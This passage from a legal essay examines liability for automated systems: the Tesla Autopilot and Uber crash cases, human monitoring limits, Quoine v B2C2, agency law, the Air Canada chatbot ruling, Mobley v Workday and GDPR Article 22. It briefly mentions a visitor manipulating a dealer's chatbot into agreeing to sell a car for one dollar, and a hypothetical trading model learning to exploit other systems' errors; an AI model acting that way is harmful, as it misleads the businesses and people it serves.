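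In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla. The Chamber objected to the size of the punitive award and argued that product liability law should not require carmakers to adopt non-standard features. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December, so Tesla may still avoid paying some or all of the damages.

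### Why Tesla was liable although McGee was driving

Tesla said that a distracted driver caused the crash and that Autopilot had nothing to do with it, according to Fortune (2025). The jury partly agreed, assigning two-thirds of the responsibility to McGee. But a driver's duty to watch the road does not relieve a manufacturer of its duty to design a reasonably safe product. In Florida, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

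Tesla could foresee inattention. After investigating a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash, the NTSB had urged Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Tesla also had a record of McGee's strikeouts.

Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, criticised Autopilot for checking drivers' attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. McGee could pass this check with a hand on the wheel and his eyes on the floor. Cummings thought a camera pointed at his face would have worked better. She also objected that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. According to the owner's manual, the automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software allowed McGee to use it on a two-lane country road.

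McGee's inattention was not an intervening act by Hart and Honoré's standard, which requires a free, deliberate and informed choice. He reached for his phone deliberately, but he did not choose to hit the Tahoe. It would also be strange if his inattention broke the causal chain, because Tesla's attention checks were meant to deal with inattentive drivers.

It was harder to prove that a better design would have prevented this crash. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee had disabled the emergency braking by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have been distracted and crashed even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without using it. A reasonable jury could have decided for Tesla on this evidence. The jurors had to consider how the car monitored its driver, where it allowed him to use Autopilot and what Tesla had told him,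 and they could do this without deciding whether Autopilot was automated or autonomous.

### The name "Autopilot"

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, later concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading because it suggested that drivers were not in control. Tesla had said in a 2016 commercial that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Two days before the Key Largo crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make cars less safe. He compared drivers to the lift operators who had been replaced by automatic lifts.

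It is less clear that any of this influenced McGee. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted that there was no evidence he had seen the commercial, and he did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car. He accepted that the car was not self-driving and would not stop for stop signs, but testified that he had expected it to stop for a parked car.

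Tesla's own survey in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. At that rate, about 7,000 of every 100,000 owners would have had a dangerous reason to stop watching. This supports Mayoral-Vilches's fear that people will supervise a machine less if its label exaggerates its independence, but only weakly, because Cummings acknowledged that she had no scientific study showing that the name confused drivers.

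Whether a car needs watching therefore affects what a company may tell its customers. Customers rely on what they are told, so a company that obscures this can be liable for the accidents that result, much as a company that advertises a weak ladder as unbreakable can be.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued in a 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*, that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

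One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots let the plane stall. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish thinks public accounts focused too much on those mistakes and too little on how automation had left pilots with less practice for such an emergency.

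Elish and Tim Hwang had earlier studied the history of aircraft autopilots and related lawsuits in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015). They found that courts kept focusing on the pilot's responsibility even as machines took over more of the flying. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), for example, an army fighter flying on autopilot collided with a small private plane. The court held that people in charge of a plane under automatic control still had to keep a constant lookout.

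That rule is sensible if the pilot has time to see the other plane and turn, but much less so if the machine hands over control too late for anyone to do anything. The important question is how much the person could have done, which can vary from one accident to another even with the same machine.

Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She was punished and Uber was not, although she had no say in its decisions about braking and staffing. But whether to watch television was entirely up to her. Suppose another operator had put her phone away and watched the road for two hours, but her attention drifted for the four seconds in which Herzberg came into view. If prosecutors charged that operator with homicide, she would be a much clearer example of a moral crumple zone, because she would have done about as well as most people can.

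In *Benavides*, by contrast, the jury ordered the company to pay $243 million even though it found the driver more at fault. One reason for the difference may be that injured people have a strong incentive to sue a company that can afford to pay them. Prosecutors have no such incentive, and it is usually easier to prove that a person was looking at a phone than that a company was criminally careless.

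### How people divide the blame

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, published in 2020 by Edmond Awad and colleagues, reports experiments on how ordinary people assign blame. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

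The Tempe and Key Largo crashes both involved this second kind of mistake, so the finding suggests that people may be too lenient towards the machine and its maker in such cases. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore do too little to make shared-control cars safer, and thought national regulation might be necessary. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, which is consistent with the study's finding. But the $200 million in punitive damages does not seem lenient, and jurors who hear weeks of evidence may not reason like people who read a short story about a crash.

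People sometimes blame machines less than humans and sometimes more. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), by Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado, compared how people blame human drivers and automated vehicles for mistakes in easy and difficult situations. Participants took the difficulty into account, but they blamed the automated vehicles more overall. This is consistent with the earlier result, because participants in the 2021 study judged a human or a machine driving alone and did not divide blame between two drivers of one car. A human supervisor may therefore attract blame that people would have directed at the machine if it had been driving unsupervised.

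### Can people do what the duty requires?

The NTSB reviewed research on how well people monitor automated systems and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". People tend to become complacent, and they are more likely to miss a failure when failures are rare. A driver whose car makes a mistake every ten minutes has good reason to stay alert. If engineers reduce that to one mistake a year, the law may still require her to watch the car constantly, but she will find this much harder to do.

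Even drivers who receive a clear signal can be slow to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton report that 26 people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control of a simulated car at motorway speed when asked to do so with no emergency. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and found that people respond faster in urgent situations and after practice, but more slowly if they are holding a device or doing another visual task.

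These times are not directly comparable with the two crashes, because the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment were under no pressure to hurry. But an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, like the one in Tempe, comes too late for anyone to react. McGee received a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before his crash. At 62 mph a car travels about 46 metres in that time, which is roughly the distance it needs to stop if the driver brakes instantly. To avoid crashing, both drivers would have had to notice the danger well before the alerts.

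People who have to watch a system because it is "only automated" may therefore be unable to do so reliably. If so, it is unfair to blame them for every lapse and unwise to treat their supervision as an adequate safety measure. The label does not show whether a person can supervise the system reliably. McGee's car had a driver-assistance system and Uber's was a prototype of a much more independent one, but both needed a person who would notice a rare mistake within a few seconds.

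A defender of such duties can reply that they still deter the worst inattention. Almost anyone can refrain from watching television, even if nobody can concentrate perfectly for two hours, and the fear of prosecution gives them a reason to do so. If Arizona had excused Vasquez because monitoring is difficult, other operators might have taken their duties less seriously. With a clear rule, a driver like McGee also knows that he should stop the car before he looks for his phone.

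This reply is convincing for phones and television, but it does not justify relying on a duty alone. Uber's operators already risked dismissal for using a phone, and some used one anyway, perhaps because the company so rarely checked. Frequent warnings may not solve the problem either. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. They became better at responding before the warnings escalated, but they often just nudged the steering wheel and soon returned to what they had been doing.

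Companies can do much more than drivers to make supervision work. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car, limited each one's time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. A legislator who wants a person to watch a machine could require measures like these, and could also require the company to test whether ordinary people notice the machine's mistakes in time after an uneventful hour.

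## A trading program's bargain and the law of agency

Around midnight on 19 April 2017, one computer program bought a cryptocurrency from another at about 250 times the market price. Nobody had a duty to watch the programs, whereas the people in the driving seats at Tempe and Key Largo had a duty to watch the road. The dispute reached Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, whose ruling in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) appears to be the first appeal decision on how the law of mistake applies when programs make a contract with each other. The majority confined its main rule to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. A lawyer could therefore also use determinism to separate automated machines from autonomous ones.

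### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It also did about 98% of the exchange's market-making, which means placing buy and sell orders so that other traders always have someone to trade with. Its software for this, the Quoter Program, based its orders on prices from other exchanges. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the Quoter Program, which could no longer get outside prices and stopped placing new orders for trades between ether and bitcoin. No alert reported the fault. Over the next six days, other traders gradually used up the remaining orders.

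Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software used the remaining orders to estimate what it would cost them to buy the ether back. Because so few orders were left, the software calculated that they might not be able to repay their loans and started buying ether for them at the best price available.

B2C2, an English trading firm, used a program that calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of the program. He knew it would stop working if it had too few orders, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for 1 ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. When the other orders ran out, the program offered ether at 10 bitcoin or slightly less, and the exchange's software accepted.

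B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, and received about 3,093 bitcoin. The trial judge counted seven trades and the majority on appeal counted 13, but they agreed on the amounts. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because a filled order was "irreversible" under the exchange's terms.

### Why somebody had to know

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, which can release someone from a contract if they made a serious mistake and the other side knew about it. The Singapore International Commercial Court (2019), which tried the case, compared it with an earlier case about laser printers. A retailer's employee had accidentally changed a printer's online price from $3,854 to $66, and 784 people ordered 4,086 printers before anyone corrected it. The buyers who sued for their printers lost because they had known the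 price was an error.

If the other side did not know of the mistake, the contract normally stands. Otherwise anyone who regretted a bargain could escape it by claiming they had privately meant something else. Singapore law has two versions of the defence. At common law, the contract is void if the other side actually knew of the mistake. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, the defence can succeed if the other side merely ought to have known, but they must also have behaved unconscionably.

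The mistake must also, at least at common law, concern a term of the contract. Under the leading case, which concerned a sale of oats, a buyer who wrongly believes that the oats are old has to take them, even if the seller knows he believes this. He can refuse them only if the seller knows he thinks the contract itself promises old oats.

The Singapore Court of Appeal decided by four votes to one that Quoine had broken its contract. The majority thought that Pulsar and Mr Tomita had made no mistake about the price as a term of the contract, because the trades took place at exactly the prices that both programs' instructions produced. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term, so the defence of mistake failed at common law. But the majority left open whether equity covers a wider range of mistakes, so it also considered what B2C2 had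 known.

### The programmer's state of mind

Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. The majority therefore held that when deterministic programs make a contract, judges should look at what the programmer knew, from the time of writing the program until the time of the contract. The knowledge of whoever is running the program also counts. If Boonen had learned on 18 April that the Quoter Program was broken and left his own program on to profit from the fault, he could not have relied on his innocence at the time he wrote his program.

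The question about Boonen was whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of them. The trial judge had found that he did not. Boonen had started with a much higher price and reduced it to 50 bitcoin, then to 10. He mainly wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something extraordinary happened in the market. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen.

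Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two academic critics of the trial judgment, had complained that it was unrealistic to expect a programmer to know about a future mistake. The majority replied that he only has to foresee the type of mistake. This is a good answer, because someone who writes a program to find prices with a missing zero, and to buy before the seller notices, knows enough about the sellers' mistakes without knowing which seller will make one.

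The words "only ever" are harder to defend. Suppose a programmer expects 19 out of 20 acceptances of his fallback price to be mistakes and the other to come from a real shortage. If the majority's question is taken literally, he keeps the profits from all 20.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that the mistake did not concern a term, so he relied on equity. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", and would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Lord Mance found the answer obvious, because Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". In Lord Mance's view, a trader who sees at once that a profit results from a fundamental error cannot in good conscience insist on keeping it.

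The majority thought this test artificial. The traders had chosen to deal in a way that meant nobody would see the terms before the contract existed, and they had not reserved a right to review it afterwards. Certainty is also valuable on an exchange, where people resell what they buy within minutes. B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Lord Mance answered that equity can refuse to cancel a contract if cancelling it would hurt an innocent third party, and that nobody had suggested it would here.

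His test is easy to apply to a price 250 times too high, but it would be much harder to apply to a price three times too high during chaotic trading, when some reasonable traders would suspect an error and others a panic. An exchange can handle such cases better than a judge by publishing a rule about which trades it will cancel. Other exchanges already had such rules in 2017, and Quoine adopted one that September. The trial judge listed the earlier lack of a rule among seven errors by Quoine, along with the lack of any mechanism to halt trading when the order book was empty.

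Quoine's carelessness makes it hard to feel much sympathy for the company. But Lord Mance pointed out that a mouse could have eaten the cable to the Quoter Program, which would have raised the same question without anyone being careless. I suspect most traders would say he has the better argument on the facts, although the majority's rule is more predictable.

### What determinism leaves out

The Singapore Court of Appeal described B2C2's program as deterministic in two senses. The program always gave the same output for the same input, and it did only what Boonen had programmed it to do, without developing responses of its own. A program can be deterministic in one sense but not the other.

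Suppose Boonen had made his program wait either one second or two, at random, before each order so that rivals could not anticipate it. The program would no longer have been deterministic in the first sense, but he would have known as much about it as before. It would be strange if his state of mind stopped mattering because of a random one-second difference in timing.

The opposite case is a learned model run deterministically. A neural network with fixed weights only multiplies and adds, so it always produces the same output from the same input. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, but an operator can set them to always choose the most likely one. Tiny rounding differences may still alter the result on some hardware. A trading network run this way would be deterministic, yet its programmer might have no idea why it set a price of 10 bitcoin.

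Even a program that keeps learning is deterministic if its input includes everything it has learned from and the starting point of its random number generator. Whether a program passes the test therefore depends partly on what one counts as its input.

A fixed program can also contain choices that its programmer never considered, as Boonen's did. This is more likely when a team writes it. For example, one programmer might set a fallback price, and a colleague might later change the conditions under which the program uses it. Neither would know what the two changes could do together, even though the program would still be deterministic.

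The majority's rule was workable because one person had chosen the number 10, and a judge could ask him why. Whether a program is deterministic is only a rough proxy for whether someone chose the price. If nobody did, as with a learned model, examining the programmer's state of mind will reveal little about the price.

The trial judge had expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state counts when a non-deterministic system makes the contract, a question the judge left open. The UK Supreme Court said in 2018 that courts are used to identifying the governing mind of a corporation and would no doubt learn to do the same for robots. But SCL's *Explainable machine learning* (2020) noted that no UK court had yet needed to do this for a robot.

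The majority's rule offers part of an answer because it counts the knowledge of whoever is running the program. Even if a firm doesn't understand its model's weights, it can see from its accounts how the model makes money. If the firm notices that most of the profits come from other people's obvious errors and leaves the model running, it knows enough to satisfy the rule.

A firm that never checks what its model is doing presents a difficult case. The model might learn by itself that absurd offers are profitable when other systems are broken, without anyone at the firm actually knowing. A court could grant relief in equity if the firm ought to have known, but Singapore law also requires unconscionable conduct, and the majority did not settle exactly what that means. Lord Mance's test would apply to this firm as it does to any other, because it concerns what a trader would have realised from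 the circumstances.

### What makes someone an agent

Quoine had asked the trial judge to treat the programs as the legal agents of the people using them. The judge declined to rule on the legal relationship between computers and their programmers, and compared B2C2's software to a kitchen blender. On the Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Low and Mik pointed out that he nevertheless accepted the rest of Quoine's argument, that the programmer's knowledge mattered. These positions are consistent, just as the Iowa judges could consider what the Brineys had intended without treating their shotgun as an agent.

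In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. Suppose a gallery sends a buyer to an auction and tells her to spend up to £10,000 on a painting. She has actual authority to bid that much. If she bids £12,000, the gallery may still have to pay if it led the auction house to believe that she could decide the price. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and it protects outsiders who cannot see an agent's private instructions. The gallery can then try to recover the extra £2,000 from her.

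The law attributes what she does within her authority to the gallery, so the contract is between the gallery and the seller. It usually attributes her relevant knowledge to the gallery too. If she realises that the auctioneer has confused two paintings, the gallery cannot claim it was unaware of the mistake.

The rules on authority suit software quite well, since people can give a program a spending limit, but the rules on knowledge suit it badly. A human agent selling ether for B2C2 that night would have seen that 10 bitcoin was an absurd price, and the law would probably have treated B2C2 as knowing it too. B2C2 kept its contract because it had used a program, which had no knowledge to attribute to B2C2. Lord Mance's test removes this advantage by considering what a person in the program's place would have realised.

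### Employees and contractors

Agency law also helps to decide who pays for accidents. If a courier carelessly knocks down a pedestrian, the courier firm is normally vicariously liable if he is its employee, but not if he is an independent contractor. In the United States, his status depends mainly on whether the firm had the right to control how he did the work, including his route, hours and vehicle, or only what he had to deliver. Courts also consider factors such as who owns the tools and whether he runs his own business. A firm can still be liable for a contractor's accident in some cases, such as when it chose an obviously unfit contractor or hired him to do especially dangerous work.

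Suppose two firms replace their couriers with robots. The first firm's dispatcher sets each robot's route and speed. The second firm gives its robots only an address and lets them determine the rest. At similar crossings, a robot from each firm fails to detect a pedestrian and breaks his leg. If judges treated robots like human workers, the first firm would look like an employer and the second like a contractor's customer. The second firm would then owe nothing, because it had given up more control.

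This is the wrong way round. A human contractor can take care, buy insurance and pay damages, so it makes some sense to make the pedestrian sue him rather than his customer, but a robot cannot pay anyone. For robots, the contractor rule makes sense only when control has passed to another company, such as a specialist that operates them and can pay for the accidents they cause.

One could object that the legal test is the right to control, not the amount of control exercised. A hospital can employ a surgeon without telling her where to cut. The second firm could lower its robots' speed limit whenever it liked, so perhaps it is an employer. This reading would avoid the worst results, but a firm could still escape liability by buying sealed robots or by agreeing with the supplier never to change their settings.

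Vicarious liability may not apply to robots at all, because it depends on another person's wrong. In a January 2026 draft statement on AI and liability, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, said that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system because the system is not a legal person, though people can still be liable for their own carelessness in using one.

To avoid this problem, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that courts judge the conduct of AI systems by objective standards, without looking for intentions. A company then could not reduce its duty of care by replacing a person with a program. For the two delivery firms, a court would ask whether a reasonably careful courier would have noticed the pedestrian, and the answer would not depend on how much freedom the robot had.

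### Software as a tool

Most of the law on automated contracts avoids these difficulties by treating software as a tool, as it does simpler machines. In a 1971 case about a car park, Lord Denning explained that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in. In 2007 the English High Court applied similar reasoning to insurers whose software issued policies without referring them to anybody, and held that the insurers were bound even by policies they did not yet know about.

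The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006, says a computer program cannot be an agent and is an instrumentality of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user faces the same legal consequences as if any other instrumentality had malfunctioned.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999 that nearly every American state has enacted, calls such programs "electronic agents", but its official commentary describes them as tools, so they are not agents in the legal sense. Under the Act, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. The commentary anticipated programs that would learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically". It left courts to interpret the definition accordingly,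 but did not suggest that the user of such a program would not be bound by the contract.

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on international trade law, takes the same approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. The commission adopted the Model Law in July 2024 and later published it with an official guide, but it has no force until a country enacts it. It applies to any "automated system", meaning a computer system that can act without a person having to review or intervene. This is roughly the no-input criterion, so the Model Law's "automated" systems include many that others call autonomous. The Model Law expressly covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems.

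Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the Model Law attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system to perform that action. To identify the user, a judge may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user cannot reject the attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. Using an automated system also does not, by itself, excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking the law.

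The guide explains that the drafters avoided the word "autonomous" because it might imply that a system has an independent will. They accepted that AI systems are distinctive because they are unpredictable, but did not let this affect whom a system's actions are attributed to.

### A chatbot's promise

The best-known attempt to blame a program for its own words is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website, where a chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy, correctly set out on another page of the website, did not allow this. When Air Canada refused the refund, Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

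Air Canada suggested, in the tribunal's words, that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this a remarkable submission. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and had not taken reasonable care to make those answers accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

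The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person. An airline is normally responsible for what its ticket desk staff tell customers in the course of their work, so calling the chatbot an agent would have led to much the same result.

The small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but the tribunal reached it without knowing what kind of chatbot Air Canada had used. Air Canada gave no information about this, so the tribunal could not tell whether somebody had written the misleading answer in advance or a language model had composed it. It did not need to know, because Moffatt would have had the same reason to rely on the answer in either case.

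### Answers that nobody should rely on

Treating software as a tool would be unfair if it meant that every output bound the user. In December 2023 a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website persuaded its chatbot to agree to sell him a new Tahoe for one dollar. The chatbot was the dealer's tool, but the visitor plainly knew that the dealer did not want to sell a car at that price. He would be unable to enforce the deal under the same rule that prevented the people who ordered $66 printers from enforcing theirs.

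The Model Law has an article for such cases that countries can choose whether to enact. It applies when a system's action is attributed to a party that could not reasonably have expected it. The other party may not rely on the action if they knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it. According to UNCITRAL, the article is aimed mainly at non-deterministic AI, but it also covers deterministic systems, faulty programming and interference by outsiders.

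The article gives no certain answer when applied to *Quoine*. Pulsar could hardly have expected the exchange's software to pay 250 times the market price on its behalf. But B2C2 can say that nobody there knew of the trades, so it could not have known what Pulsar expected. Pulsar can reply that any reasonable trader who saw the price would have known. Lord Mance and the majority disagreed on nearly the same point. The drafters considered a separate rule on how to establish a user's state of mind, which would have pointed judges to the system's design and the circumstances in which it was put into operation, but they left the matter to judges.

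The article does avoid the problem with determinism. A fixed program with a forgotten fallback price and a learned model that produces strange valuations can both act in ways their users could not reasonably have expected, and the same two questions apply to both.

The guide acknowledges the fair complaint that the article helps only people who use automated systems, although UNCITRAL normally tries to apply the same rules to contracts however people make them. Someone whose employee sent out an absurd offer by hand would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which may be stricter. Changing the law of mistake for everyone would be neater, but getting dozens of countries to agree to that would be much harder.

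### *Mobley v Workday*

In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal case in California, the alleged agent is the company that supplies the program, rather than the program itself. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's recruitment software and that employers rejected him every time. One rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He claims the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

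Workday argued that it was not an employer and that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the main discrimination claims to go ahead. American discrimination law can apply to an employer's agents, and she held that Workday could be one if employers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. She also saw no good reason to treat software differently from human decision-makers, because doing so could leave a large gap in the discrimination laws. In May 2025, she let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

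Part of the reasoning seems to support distinguishing automated from autonomous software. Judge Lin stressed that Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, took part in the decision rather than just applying employers' criteria by rote. A supplier whose program only sorted applications according to a customer's instructions might not have been an agent.

The important difference is who chose the criteria. If an employer tells a supplier to reject everyone without a driving licence, and the supplier's program does so, the employer has made that decision. If the supplier writes its own fixed rule that rejects anyone who left school before 1995, it has taken over part of the decision, even though its program is just as simple. The same is true if the supplier uses a learned model to score applicants, because the employer did not choose how the model scores them. A supplier can therefore take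 over the employer's task with or without machine learning.

The contractor analogy fits Workday because it is a company that can test its software, change it and pay damages. It therefore makes sense to ask how much of the work its customers delegated to it. The employers can still be responsible even if Workday is too, because a principal does not normally escape a duty by delegating it to an agent.

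### Programs that shop for people

The AI agents people now use to book travel and buy goods raise a question about authority that older trading programs seldom did. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop on its users' behalf. Perplexity argued that an assistant acting on a customer's instructions should have the same permissions as the customer. Amazon replied that it could decide which software entered its shop, and in March 2026 a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. Agency law does not settle this dispute, because a principal can authorise an agent to act for her but cannot give the agent permission to enter someone else's property. A shop may refuse to deal with a customer's agent, whether that agent is software or a human personal shopper.

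Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law to analyse AI agents but warns that the law's usual remedies may not work on them. Principals traditionally keep agents in line with incentives, monitoring and the threat of penalties. A program that takes thousands of actions an hour, for reasons nobody can interpret, is difficult to monitor, and it has no salary that a principal could withhold. A July 2025 discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales raised the more radical possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, but did not recommend it.

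A more modest proposal is to record an agent's authority in a form that sellers can check. In September 2025, Google announced a payment protocol in which a customer signs a digital "mandate" setting out what the agent may buy. A customer might authorise two concert tickets for no more than £150 in total. If the agent tries to pay £400, the seller can see that it has exceeded its instructions, as an auction house could if the gallery's buyer had to show a letter stating her limit. The seller would then have little excuse for treating the purchase as authorised.

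A mandate is less helpful to the customer if the agent spends £140 on two seats behind a pillar. She authorised the purchase and the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake, so on the tool view the tickets are hers. If the agent was badly designed, she may have a claim against the company that supplied it. Her claim against the seller would be no stronger if a learned model had picked the seats than if the program had followed a fixed rule to buy the cheapest pair.

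## Data protection law and decisions made solely by machine

Banks and employers can reject applications for loans and jobs without anyone reading them. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision seriously affects them.

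"Automated" has a special meaning in data protection law. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, processing is automated if it happens without human intervention. This is close to the no-input criterion, and it covers both a learned model and a one-line spreadsheet formula written by a person.

Article 22 therefore sets a lower technical threshold than those found in debates about weapons. The Pentagon reserves its senior review for weapons that select their own targets, and Roff would ban only those that learn. The duty to protect people under Article 22 applies even to simple automation. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 give the example of speeding fines imposed purely on evidence from cameras. But a far more sophisticated system may fall outside the article if a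 person considers its advice and then makes the decision.

### When Article 22 applies

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), first interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that the article applies if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples of significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

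If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law containing suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The CJEU treats the rule as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

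A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on each machine decision. The 2018 guidelines say that a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic.

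### The SCHUFA score

SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to erase entries she believed were wrong.

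SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the German state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

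The Wiesbaden court found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a score that was too low led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice of the European Union held that if a score plays such a determining role, the credit agency has already made a decision about the person when it calculates the score.

The court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its scoring. The bank might have to explain the scoring to OQ but would be unable to, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates a score.

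That is a good reason, but the ruling fits less well with the right to human intervention. A SCHUFA employee can correct a score but cannot approve a loan. If the bank's staff follow the score without thinking, the applicant also needs someone at the bank to reconsider the decision.

The bank's refusal rate is also imperfect evidence of whether its staff review the files. Suppose 100 people with low scores apply for loans, and 97 of them cannot afford the repayments. A careful loan officer who studies every file will refuse those 97, while one who never opens a file will refuse all 100. To tell which kind of officer a bank has, an investigator would have to look at what happened to the three applicants who could afford the repayments.

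The judges based their decision on how heavily lenders relied on SCHUFA's result. They did not ask whether the method behind it was simple or complex, or whether it learned.

### Explaining a refusal

In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good, so she could not tell what had gone wrong.

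In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. One suitable method might be to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if her income had been €200 a month higher.

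A company can give this kind of explanation for a learned model too, by changing one input and running the model again. Under the judgment, complexity does not relieve a company of the duty to explain. The method's weakness is that if a model uses fifty inputs, many different changes might have reversed the result, and the company can choose which to mention. It might tell a customer about her income and leave out her postcode.

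Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A country cannot automatically exclude the right to an explanation in every case involving a trade secret.

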